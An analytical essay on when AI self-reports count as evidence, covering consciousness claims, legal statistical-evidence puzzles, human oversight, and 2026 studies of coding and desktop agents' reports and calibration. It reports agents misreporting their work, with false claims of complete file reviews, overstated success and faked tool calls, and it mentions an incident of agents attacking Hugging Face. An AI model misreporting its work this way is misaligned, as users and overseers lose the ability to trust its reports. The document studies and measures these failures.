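The annotators who choose between answers see only text. If a model had experiences and its denials were sometimes false, preference optimisation would not detect the mistake, and the model would go on denying its experiences at the same rate. For this reason, Šekrst treats trained denials, affirmations and expressions of uncertainty alike. Neither a company nor a campaigner can settle whether a chatbot has experiences by quoting what it was trained to say about them. Her argument doesn't weaken the case of a sceptic who never relied on the model's word.

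Šekrst wants such statements excluded as evidence about a model's inner states, as a court excludes misleading testimony, and not merely given less weight. To be admissible, a report would have to meet three requirements:

- Its content stays the same when the question is reframed, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer.
- "I" refers to the system under every framing.
- Either no training stage made the statement the model's default, or an experiment shows that the report depends on an internal state that researchers can identify without relying on such reports.

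The last clause rules out some experiments that look persuasive. Junsol Kim and colleagues got models to claim consciousness by adding a pattern of internal activity built from the difference between affirming and denying answers. Šekrst thinks this shows only that the claim depends on the model's disposition to make it.

The first requirement seems too strict. A witness who changes their account under leading questions may still have seen the accident, so it makes sense to ask neutral questions instead. If a model's answers change with a question's framing, something other than its internal state affects them, but the state may affect them too.

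Knowing where a report's words came from doesn't show whether the reported state caused the report either. A talking smoke alarm plays a recording from the factory, but smoke determines when it plays. People also learn words like "pain" from others. Šekrst replies that there is independent evidence that human reports depend on inner states, such as reports changing with the strength of a stimulus, and that nobody has produced such evidence for the statements she studied. She therefore says that these models have not met the causation condition, which is a weaker claim than saying that they violate it.

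Her models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the assistants most people use. If someone altered the internal states of models this small and their reports stayed the same, it would be unclear whether reports in general lack a causal connection to internal states or small models lack the capacity for one. Larger models have sometimes correctly reported concepts that experimenters inserted into their internal activity. Šekrst accepts this as limited evidence of the right kind.

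### Whether more varied tests would be enough

A reliabilist can reply that the tax chatbot never had a good record. If ten versions of it were tested, with accuracies from 50% to 95%, "I am 90% accurate" would be false of most of them. A chatbot that looked up its latest test score would be right each time. The difference in causes shows up as a difference in error rates, so a separate causal condition is unnecessary. Goldman's theory, like Durán's, can count such untried cases because Goldman defined reliability as a high percentage of truths "in a given world or worlds", as Fricker notes in *Unreliable Testimony*.

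But the errors appear only if the test includes cases where the two explanations predict different reports. A coding agent might, for example, learn to write "All files reviewed" whenever a job lasts more than twenty minutes.

| What happened | Length of job | Did the agent write "All files reviewed"? | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read every file | 40 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| A tester interrupted the review | 5 minutes | No | Yes |
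| The agent spent the whole job on one difficult file | 40 minutes | Yes | No |

A tester who tried only complete and interrupted reviews would find no errors and might conclude that the line depended on reading the files. In a similar example from Dretske, every sphere in some setting happens to be plastic, but a signal may depend on an object being spherical without depending on it being plastic.

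Testing more cases at random won't reliably solve this problem. If the revealing case comes up once in 1,000 jobs, a random sample of 100 jobs has about a 90% chance of missing it. The tester has to think of the rival explanation and build a case in which the two explanations predict different results.

By then, the reliabilist is running the test that the causal view recommends, which is to change the state while holding other things fixed. For file reviews, the two views therefore call for much the same experiment. Thinking about causes helps the tester choose which cases to include. The tester also needs the error rate, which measures how closely the report follows the facts, because a report can have the right cause and still be too noisy to use.

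The views differ on states like distress, for which testers can't arrange the cases, so reliabilists have no error rate to measure. Proponents of the causal view can't test the report directly either, but under their view, the default is that nobody should cite it as evidence for or against the state's presence until someone shows that the report depends on the state.

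## The view that someone must be answerable, whatever the accuracy

Suppose a benefits office has an AI agent read claimants' files and report whether they still qualify for disability payments. The agent writes of one claimant, Maria, "I read every document in the file, and none supports the claim." The office stops her payments. But the agent had missed a letter from her doctor. The office had tested the agent's reports and found that they depend on what is in the files, as the causal view requires. Of the 10,000 reports that led the office to stop payments last year, 99% were correct.

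That still leaves 100 people who lost their payments by mistake. Maria gains nothing from knowing that the other 9,900 reports were right. She needs to know why her payments stopped, so she can point out the letter the agent missed, and she needs someone who can look at the letter and restore the payments. If the agent has missed letters in other files too, someone must have the authority to stop the office using it, and someone should take the blame for the harm. Halving the error rate would still leave 50 people in Maria's position, with no more help than she had.

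On the third view of standards, a rule should ensure that someone is answerable, as well as securing accuracy. An agent can't be answerable in this sense because, although it may write "I take full responsibility", it can't pay Maria compensation, resign or appear in court.

### The moral "wrapper"

Smart and colleagues, writing as researchers at Google, accept the reliabilist view that people can be justified in believing a program's output because it is usually right, even if nobody can explain how the program works.

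Smart and colleagues argue that a good record is not enough when a program's output helps to decide whether someone stays in prison or gets a loan. In law, medicine and banking, institutions expect such decisions to be open to challenge and new information, and expect the decision-maker to show how the decision fits its setting and the moral limits there. A good record doesn't meet these expectations. Smart and colleagues therefore want organisations to put a moral "wrapper" of human processes around a program's outputs, and to design and test those processes carefully.

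One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. A score may reflect the rate of re-arrest in a group of 10,000 prisoners, but a prisoner can't tell the program what makes his case different. This part of the argument is now dated, because he could explain his circumstances to a language model, which might revise its assessment. The revision would be of little use to him if the model accepted every objection, good or bad, or if nobody had a duty to act on it.

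A reliabilist could also count the procedures around a program, such as appeals, as part of the process being measured. Appeals correct mistakes, so a program with an appeals system may be more accurate than the program alone. But if correcting mistakes were the only reason to have appeals, an office could abolish them once its program made few enough mistakes. Someone who holds that people must be answerable whatever the accuracy has to say that Maria is owed a hearing even if hearings rarely change the result.

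### The gatecrasher

A puzzle about evidence in court suggests that a person can have grounds to object to a decision based only on a rate. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is therefore 0.501. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so it seems that the organisers should win if they sue A for the price of admission.

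Cohen thought this would be plainly unjust. The organisers could bring the same case against everyone in the seats and collect 1,000 payments, although 499 people had already paid. Few philosophers who have written about such cases would hold A liable. Ross, one of these philosophers, describes defending liability on bare statistics as "heretical" in recent discussion.

The number of mistakes doesn't explain what is wrong, because the court would make 499 mistakes by finding all 1,000 spectators liable and 501 by clearing them all. A higher probability doesn't remove the problem either. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version of the case in which only ten of the thousand bought tickets. A court that convicted everyone would be right 99% of the time, as often as the benefits office, but it still seems wrong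 to convict one spectator on that figure alone.

Cohen blamed the use of ordinary probability, in which the two sides' chances must add up to one. A gets 0.499 only because the organisers get 0.501, as if the two sides were dividing a fixed quantity of merit. He wanted courts to compare the strength of each side's case instead, so that they could find that the organisers had hardly any case. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) treats the puzzle as a matter of fairness, because a verdict based only on numbers may lack a coherent account of what the defendant did.

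### Whether all evidence is statistical

Courts rely on evidence that may be wrong, but they don't judge it by its accuracy alone. Enoch and colleagues give the example of a bus that causes harm. In one version, an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In another, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will typically accept the eyewitness testimony and reject the market-share evidence, although the chance of a mistake is 30% in both cases.

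Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer most probably would not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness probably would not have said "Blue Bus". But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would still have blamed it.

They find the same difference outside the law. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but you haven't seen the result. Most people would say you don't know that your ticket lost. Now suppose you hold a ticket with better odds and read in the newspaper that other numbers won. Most people would say you do know that it lost, even if the chance of a misprint means the overall probability of error is still one in a million. The newspaper would probably have printed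 your numbers if your ticket had won.

Likelihood ratios also illustrate this point. The market share is a base rate, and it is the same whichever company's bus caused the harm, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose instead that Blue Bus owns half the buses, and that the witness, who names the right company 70% of the time, says "Blue Bus". The probability that a Blue Bus vehicle caused the harm is again 70%, but her statement has raised it from 50%, with a likelihood ratio of 70% / 30%, or about 2.3.

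Sensitivity is close to Šekrst's test for machine self-reports, which is whether the report would have been different had the state been different. (Enoch and colleagues reject the theory that knowledge itself requires a causal link.) On this test, the report about Maria's file is more like eyewitness testimony than market-share evidence, because the agent read most of her file and would probably have written something else if it had noticed the letter. If the office had stopped her payments because 99% of claimants in her district no longer qualified, she would have been in the gatecrasher's position.

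The puzzle therefore supports the causal view more directly than it supports the view that someone must be answerable. A sensitive report can still be wrong, as it was about Maria, and its sensitivity does not give her anyone to complain to.

### Whether a rule should care

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should reject statistics just because statistics can't provide knowledge. They ask you to choose between two criminal court systems for your children to live under. One convicts only on sensitive evidence. The other is less careful about this but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they call choosing the first a kind of fetishism about knowledge. Günther (2025) ties the verdict more closely to belief, arguing in *Probability of Guilt* that a court should convict exactly when it is rational to believe the defendant is guilty.

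Enoch and colleagues do think the law has a practical reason to care about sensitivity. They adapt Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of a defendant's character. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket, and 98% of the people inside have climbed the fence. If the court convicts on that percentage, John will be convicted even if he pays, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to pay. A court that relies on a video of the fence does give him a reason, because the video will show whether he climbed it.

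This argument also applies to vendors of AI systems. Suppose a hospital accepts any AI scribe based on the average error rate of all scribes on the market. A vendor that halves its own error rate barely changes that average and gains almost nothing. If the standard instead required an error rate for each vendor's own product, the vendor would benefit from the improvement.

Enoch and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't apply everywhere. If relying on a statistic doesn't weaken anyone's incentives, or if other practical considerations outweigh the damage to incentives, they see no practical reason for the law to reject the statistic. They also think it reasonable to avoid the sandwiches at a deli with a poor record. A developer who uses an agent's past accuracy to decide whether to check its work is in a similar position, because that decision doesn't accuse or penalise anyone.

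Maria's case is different because the office is taking something away from her. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a rule by how individualised it is, how uncertain it is and how much harm it may do. These criteria seem a better guide than a ban on statistics. The office could use a rate to decide whose files to read first, but it should need evidence specific to Maria before stopping her payments.

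### A human decision or a better machine

People who want someone to be answerable often ask for a human to make the decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers several arguments for a right to this, including accuracy across the population and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Huq accepts that machines have flaws, but says the aim should be "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024).

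Appeals to humans can make matters worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents appeal against low grades their children deserved, and flawed human reviewers raise some of the grades.

Suppose a program grades 1,000 pupils and gets 100 grades wrong. Twenty pupils whose grades are too low appeal, and so do 180 pupils who deserved their low grades. The reviewers raise 15 of the 20 grades that were too low and 27 of the 180 that were correct. This corrects 15 mistakes but adds 27, so 112 grades are now wrong. The reviewers' likelihood ratio is 75% / 15%, or 5. The appeals would reduce the number of mistakes only if this ratio exceeded 9, because nine pupils with correct grades appealed for every pupil with a wrong one.

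This is a serious problem for anyone who takes "whatever the accuracy" literally. A hearing that leaves more people with the wrong result is hard to defend, at least if a better kind of hearing is available. Psyche's article recommends reviewing the program's overall performance as well as single cases, and an overall review might find the cause of many wrong grades at once.

But Huq's proposal also needs people who are answerable. A right to a well-calibrated decision is useful only if someone must disclose the error rates, a court can hear the complaint and an organisation must obey the court. His argument counts against requiring a human to make each decision, which is a narrower demand than requiring humans to answer for a machine's decisions.

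### Overseers who catch nothing

Governments have often tried to make someone answerable by requiring a person to check what the machine does. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, and Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government in the United States.

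Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found two flaws. First, the evidence, including experiments on human overseers, suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies and vendors gain a false sense of security and can blame mistakes on the person who was supposed to catch them. The Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) quoted Green as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases.

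An overseer could do harm. Suppose the benefits office hires someone to approve each decision to stop payments, and they catch 5% of the mistakes. With 10,000 decisions a year, the number of people who wrongly lose their payments falls from 100 to 95. But if the overseer's presence persuades ministers to extend the system to 30,000 decisions, the number rises to 285. If these mistakes become public, the office can say that the overseer was responsible because they approved them.

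The main objection to the view that someone must be answerable is that an overseer who catches nothing is worse than no overseer if people relax because of the overseer. In response, Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and give empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Green would also reduce the blame placed on the people who operate the system.

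Green therefore shares the reliabilists' demand for measurement and applies it to the overseer as well as the algorithm. He adds that the agency should not be the only judge of whether the evidence is good enough. His view is compatible with that of Smart and colleagues, who also wanted organisations to test their human processes but didn't explain how.

The objection also conflates two jobs, catching mistakes and answering for them. The head of the benefits office doesn't need to read Maria's file to be answerable for what happened to her. The head chose the agent, decided how many cases each overseer must approve in a day and can suspend the whole system. Blaming the head makes more sense than blaming an overseer who had two minutes for each file and no power to change the workload.

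An office can also measure how well it does the second job. If 100 people wrongly lose their payments, 40 of them appeal and 30 win, then 70 still lack money they are entitled to. The office could also record how long each successful appeal took and run a drill to see how quickly staff can take the agent out of use. These figures would show whether the arrangements work in practice, but they wouldn't settle how much delay or how many uncorrected mistakes the public should accept. Public approval doesn't guarantee a fair answer either, since claimants like Maria may be a small minority of voters.

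## How accurately AI agents report their own work

Agents' reports on their own work should be the most likely place for measured error rates to ground a standard, because others can check the reports against a log. Researchers published several such rates in 2026. Most are high, and one of the lower ones is for reports that contain almost no evidence.

### Reviews that agents said they had finished

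Smyth and colleagues call their file-review test OverclaimBench. In three of its five scenarios, an agent reviews code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of a company's server configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). In the other two, it vets 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to hide anything. Each scenario was short enough for each commercial model to handle at once, so these models did not skip files for lack of room.

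The team ran eight commercial models in their makers' own coding programs and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

The researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a billing service that returned customers' full card numbers, or a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. They first confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would report each defect, and that it no longer did so once they repaired the defect or withheld one of the files needed to find it.

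A program then counted the files each agent had touched, including any file where the agent had touched only a single line. Agents touched every file in only 366 runs. For the other 774, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched files, and judged whether the agent had disclosed that it hadn't touched them all.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
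|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Skipped files and left this out | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Smyth's team call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it falsely claims the review was complete or omits the gap. Such reports accompanied 80.4% of incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports, 36 in 61 incomplete runs, falsely claimed a complete review. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but omitted the gap in another 54.

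Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other claims were true but could mislead. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. It had done so, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it, and the agent had looked inside only 136. A reader could easily have taken the report to mean that the agent had read everything, but an error rate based only on false sentences would not have counted it.

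To test the judge, the researchers had it label each incomplete review eight times. All eight labels agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. Most of the disagreements were over whether an agent had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. The researchers report no comparison with human labels, so this is evidence of the judge's consistency but not of its accuracy.

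### What a false claim of completeness costs

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file, probably because they hadn't read the evidence. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

The agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more defects, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot, so the 1.8 should not be read as the effect of overclaiming itself. The false claim instead affects what the user does next. If an agent skips 113 proofs but claims to have checked them all, the user has no reason to look at the skipped proofs, which an accurate report would have pointed out.

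OverclaimBench's counts give only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio for the claim "I read every file", because the judge never examined what agents wrote after complete reviews. If all 366 agents that touched every file said so, the true-positive rate would be 100% and the false-positive rate 52.8% (409 / 774), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The precision of the claim would be 47.2% (366 / 775), so even in this best case, a claim of a complete review would be wrong more often than right.

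In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited six of the models from handing part of the reading to subagents, which are helper copies that work in parallel. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But when a review was incomplete, agents were less likely to disclose the gap, and the share of misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to about 183, so users were better off overall.

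Smyth's team suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because a grader who sees only the final message may prefer a confident claim of completeness to an honest account of partial work. On the causal view, such a claim would have the wrong source, since it would come from graders' preferences and not from what the agent read. The team did not test this explanation. They note that OpenAI trained an earlier model by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks, and that the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

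These rates come from demanding reviews, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

### Why precision can favour the less informative report

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on the same 361 desktop tasks, such as brightening an image in a presentation and saving it under a given name. The stronger agent was a system built on qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The paper is mainly about an alarm that monitors an agent's behaviour without relying on its reports. The counts and precision below come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from those counts.

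| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Tasks failed | 71 | 248 |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
| Precision | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| True-positive rate | 267 / 290 = 92.1% | 96 / 113 = 85.0% |
| False-positive rate | 64 / 71 = 90.1% | 118 / 248 = 47.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.02 | 1.79 |
| Chance of success before the claim | 80.3% | 31.3% |
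| Chance of success after the claim | 80.7% | 44.9% |

A standard that required 80% of an agent's success claims to be correct would accept the stronger agent's reports and reject the weaker agent's. The stronger agent meets this standard because it solves most tasks. It claimed success almost as often when it failed as when it succeeded, so its claim barely changes the odds that it solved a given task. The weaker agent's success claims are wrong more often than right, but they are better evidence of which tasks it solved.

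Suppose that checking a task takes ten minutes and always reveals any failure. Without a report from the stronger agent, checking is worthwhile if a missed failure would waste more than about 50.8 minutes. After the agent claims success, that threshold rises to about 51.7 minutes. The claim would therefore change the user's decision only if a missed failure would waste between about 50.8 and 51.7 minutes.

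A user who wants the task done should still prefer the agent that solves 80% of tasks to the one that solves 31%. A standard for relying on agents' reports needs to include the likelihood ratio, which compares those reports, or at least the base rate next to the precision.

Some of the 361 tasks were impossible, and the stronger agent earned credit for refusing 20 of them before it began. Those refusals probably account for most of the 23 solved tasks on which it did not claim success. Without the refusals, its likelihood ratio would be about 1.10, which is still very low.

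The weaker agent's ratio may overstate how informative its reports are. It did not claim success in 147 runs, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit. If these are largely the same runs, the agent claimed success nearly every time it stopped by itself, and a user would learn little from its reports beyond whether a run had hit the limit.

The stronger agent never declared a failure while carrying out a task, although it had a command to do so. Its instructions may partly explain this. They reserved the command for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier stage's verdict that a task was possible. That stage wrongly judged seven impossible tasks to be possible. In four of them, the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task couldn't be done, then deferred to the verdict. All seven runs ended with a false claim of success. The same model might have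 a different false-positive rate under different instructions.

The agent's working notes were more informative than its final claim. Kumar and colleagues searched the notes for phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles", and found at least one in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. Failed runs were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to contain such a phrase. Part of this difference reflects length, since failed runs lasted 2.4 times as long and gave the agent more chances to write one. The agent's claims were also less accurate in longer runs, falling from 88% correct when made within ten steps to 41% when made after fifty.

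### What coding agents overstate

OverclaimBench and the desktop tasks each test one kind of claim. Yang and colleagues studied a wider range of claims in real conversations between developers and coding agents. They sorted the 339 withdrawn or corrected claims that they could settle from the records.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after sending the changes to the wrong repository |
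| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version "deployed and healthy", when the health check concerned the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one kind. In the largest group of claims that overstated success, with 110 claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the agent promised that the software would work under conditions it didn't handle, and in 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. In one of those 56 cases, an agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin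 should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

Most of these agents had done real work, so a reader who looked for signs of effort would have found plenty. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before sending the changes to the wrong place.

The shares cover only mistakes that users noticed and agents conceded. A program that still crashes is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why it crashed, so faulty explanations may be more common than 12.4% suggests. To estimate how often reports contain false or unsupported claims, Yang's team separately sampled 435 reports, regardless of whether users had complained. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57.

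This figure is a share of all sampled reports and counts any kind of bad claim. It can't be compared directly with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench, which is a share of incomplete reviews and concerns only whether the agent disclosed the gap.

### When a log can replace the report

Developers can get many of the facts about an agent's work from a log instead of from the agent. A program can use the log to report how many files the agent opened (say, 41 of 100), which commands ran, which tests passed and which repository received the changes. A standard could require this kind of report and give no weight to the agent's own account of the same facts. Such a report would have exposed the "Done" in Yang's example if the log recorded where the changes went.

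A log is an independent check on an agent's self-report only if the agent cannot forge it. Smyth's team cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Even a secure log shows only that text reached the agent, not how the agent interpreted it. When Smyth's team gave a model one defective proof to sign off, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. In each of these runs, the log would show that the whole proof had reached the model.

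A log is also a poor guide to what an agent concluded. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents industrial data in which some early checks failed and so ruled out later analyses. For example, measurements from a gauge that is too imprecise can't be usefully compared. Experts reviewed 32 cases in which the agent had taken the wrong route after a failed check. In 17, the report stated a conclusion or recommended an action that the check had ruled out. Someone judging from the log alone would also have faulted the other 15 reports, but in those cases the agent had left the invalid result out of its report or used an acceptable alternative.

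Peng and colleagues estimate that 47% of reports relied on invalid evidence across the wider set of failed checks that agents reached (interval 31% to 61%). These errors concern what the evidence supports, so finding them required people who understood the analysis.

A model can also compare each claim with the log. Yang's team built a detector that caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in its sample and wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the faithful ones. A flag from the detector therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 39, far above that of either agent's claim of success on the desktop tasks. The team warns that its human annotations and the detector may share errors, and the detector can't recover facts missing from the log.

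### What informative reports would look like

An improvement in agents' reports has to appear as a lower false-positive rate, which is the share of failed runs that agents report as successes. A rise in precision would not be enough, because precision also rises when agents solve more tasks.

Suppose the stronger agent still solved 290 tasks and claimed success on 267 of them, but claimed success on only 14 of its 71 failures instead of 64. The likelihood ratio would be about 4.7, and a claim of success would raise the probability that the task had succeeded from 80% to 95%. For that probability to reach 99%, the agent could claim success on at most two of its failures.

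Limited evidence suggests that agents' admissions of failure or partial completion are already more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. With only 21 admissions, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

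If agents were rewarded simply for making admissions, they could easily exploit this by adding "some parts may be incomplete" to everything they wrote. Yang's team propose comparing three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. The work should get the same score in all three cases, and only the accurate report should score well as a report.

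The most demanding test would measure whether a report adds any information to the log. OverclaimBench has most of the data for this test, since it records which defects an agent had the evidence to find and which it missed. Researchers could take the reviews in which the agent had read all the evidence for a defect and ask it to name the files it was least sure about. If it named files with missed defects much more often than other files, its report would be evidence of missed defects that can't be found in the log.

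## Whether stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers

An agent that named the files it was least sure about would be reporting its confidence. In most research on such reports, a model instead answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is right, such as 80%. Developers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer, but users normally see only what the model writes.

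*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two chances that a model's stated confidence can refer to. Before the model starts work, its confidence can only be about how often it would solve the problem. Afterwards, it can be about whether this particular solution is right. People need the first number to choose which problem to give the model and the second to decide whether to rely on a finished answer.

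### Measuring calibration

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p that it states,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p.

A model's stated confidence matches its rate of correct answers if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right in the long run. Testers have too few answers at each exact percentage to check this directly, so they group answers into bands of similar confidence.

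Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, and the model solved nine of the remaining 87. A program checked the nine proofs, a few of which assume some geometric facts.

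| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

Perfect calibration would make every gap zero. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

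calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average stated confidence − share correct|.

The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its rate of correct answers, weighted by the number of problems at each confidence level, is (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87, or 51.3 points (usually written as 0.513). The stated probabilities implied that the model would solve about 54 of the 87 problems. The test leaves out every problem the model rated below 50%, and the model might have been underconfident on those.

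Calibration error depends on where the tester draws the bands, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a band cancel out. The Brier score avoids bands. It is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected cost is

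(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A system gets its lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being correct. Even then, the expected score depends on that chance, so Brier scores from easy and hard tests aren't comparable. ChatGPT scored 0.351 on the conjectures, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

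Suppose ChatGPT had instead stated 10.3% confidence for all 87 problems, matching the share it solved. Its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.093, far better than its actual score. But a mathematician could not have used those numbers to decide which problems to give it.

The constant 10.3% lacks discrimination, the tendency of right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect score is 1, and a system that always states the same number scores 0.5.

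ChatGPT scored 0.714. There are 9 × 78 = 702 ways to pair a solved problem with an unsolved one, and the solved problem had the higher number in about 501 of them. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems could have taken the 17 that ChatGPT rated at 75% or more, and it solved four of those. Choosing 17 at random would have yielded fewer than two on average. So the badly calibrated numbers were more useful for this purpose than perfectly calibrated ones that never varied. (The evidence is thin, since there were only nine solutions and some of the problems yielded to the same argument.)

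AUROC has the opposite blind spot. Dividing all of ChatGPT's probabilities by ten would leave it at 0.714, because only the order counts.

In practice, models can also have a low calibration error while showing little sign that they can tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) had models write proofs for 398 problems in theoretical computer science and state their confidence in each. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration errors in the comparison, at about two points. But a checking program accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so it could have achieved this by stating very low confidence every time, without any idea which proofs were good. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had a larger calibration error, 10.8 points, but 18.1% of its proofs were accepted, so ranking the two by calibration error would favor the model that proved far less.

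### How well models do

Developers rarely publish any of these measures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The extra work is hardly an excuse, since on any test with right and wrong answers the developer only has to ask the model for a numerical confidence rating as well.

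ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. They kept the questions private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter were about things the model had no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The rest tested arithmetic, spatial reasoning and the recall of exact words from well-known books. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

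The last column of the table, calculated from each accuracy figure, gives the Brier score that the model or person would have got by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence every time.

| | Share correct | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score from a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
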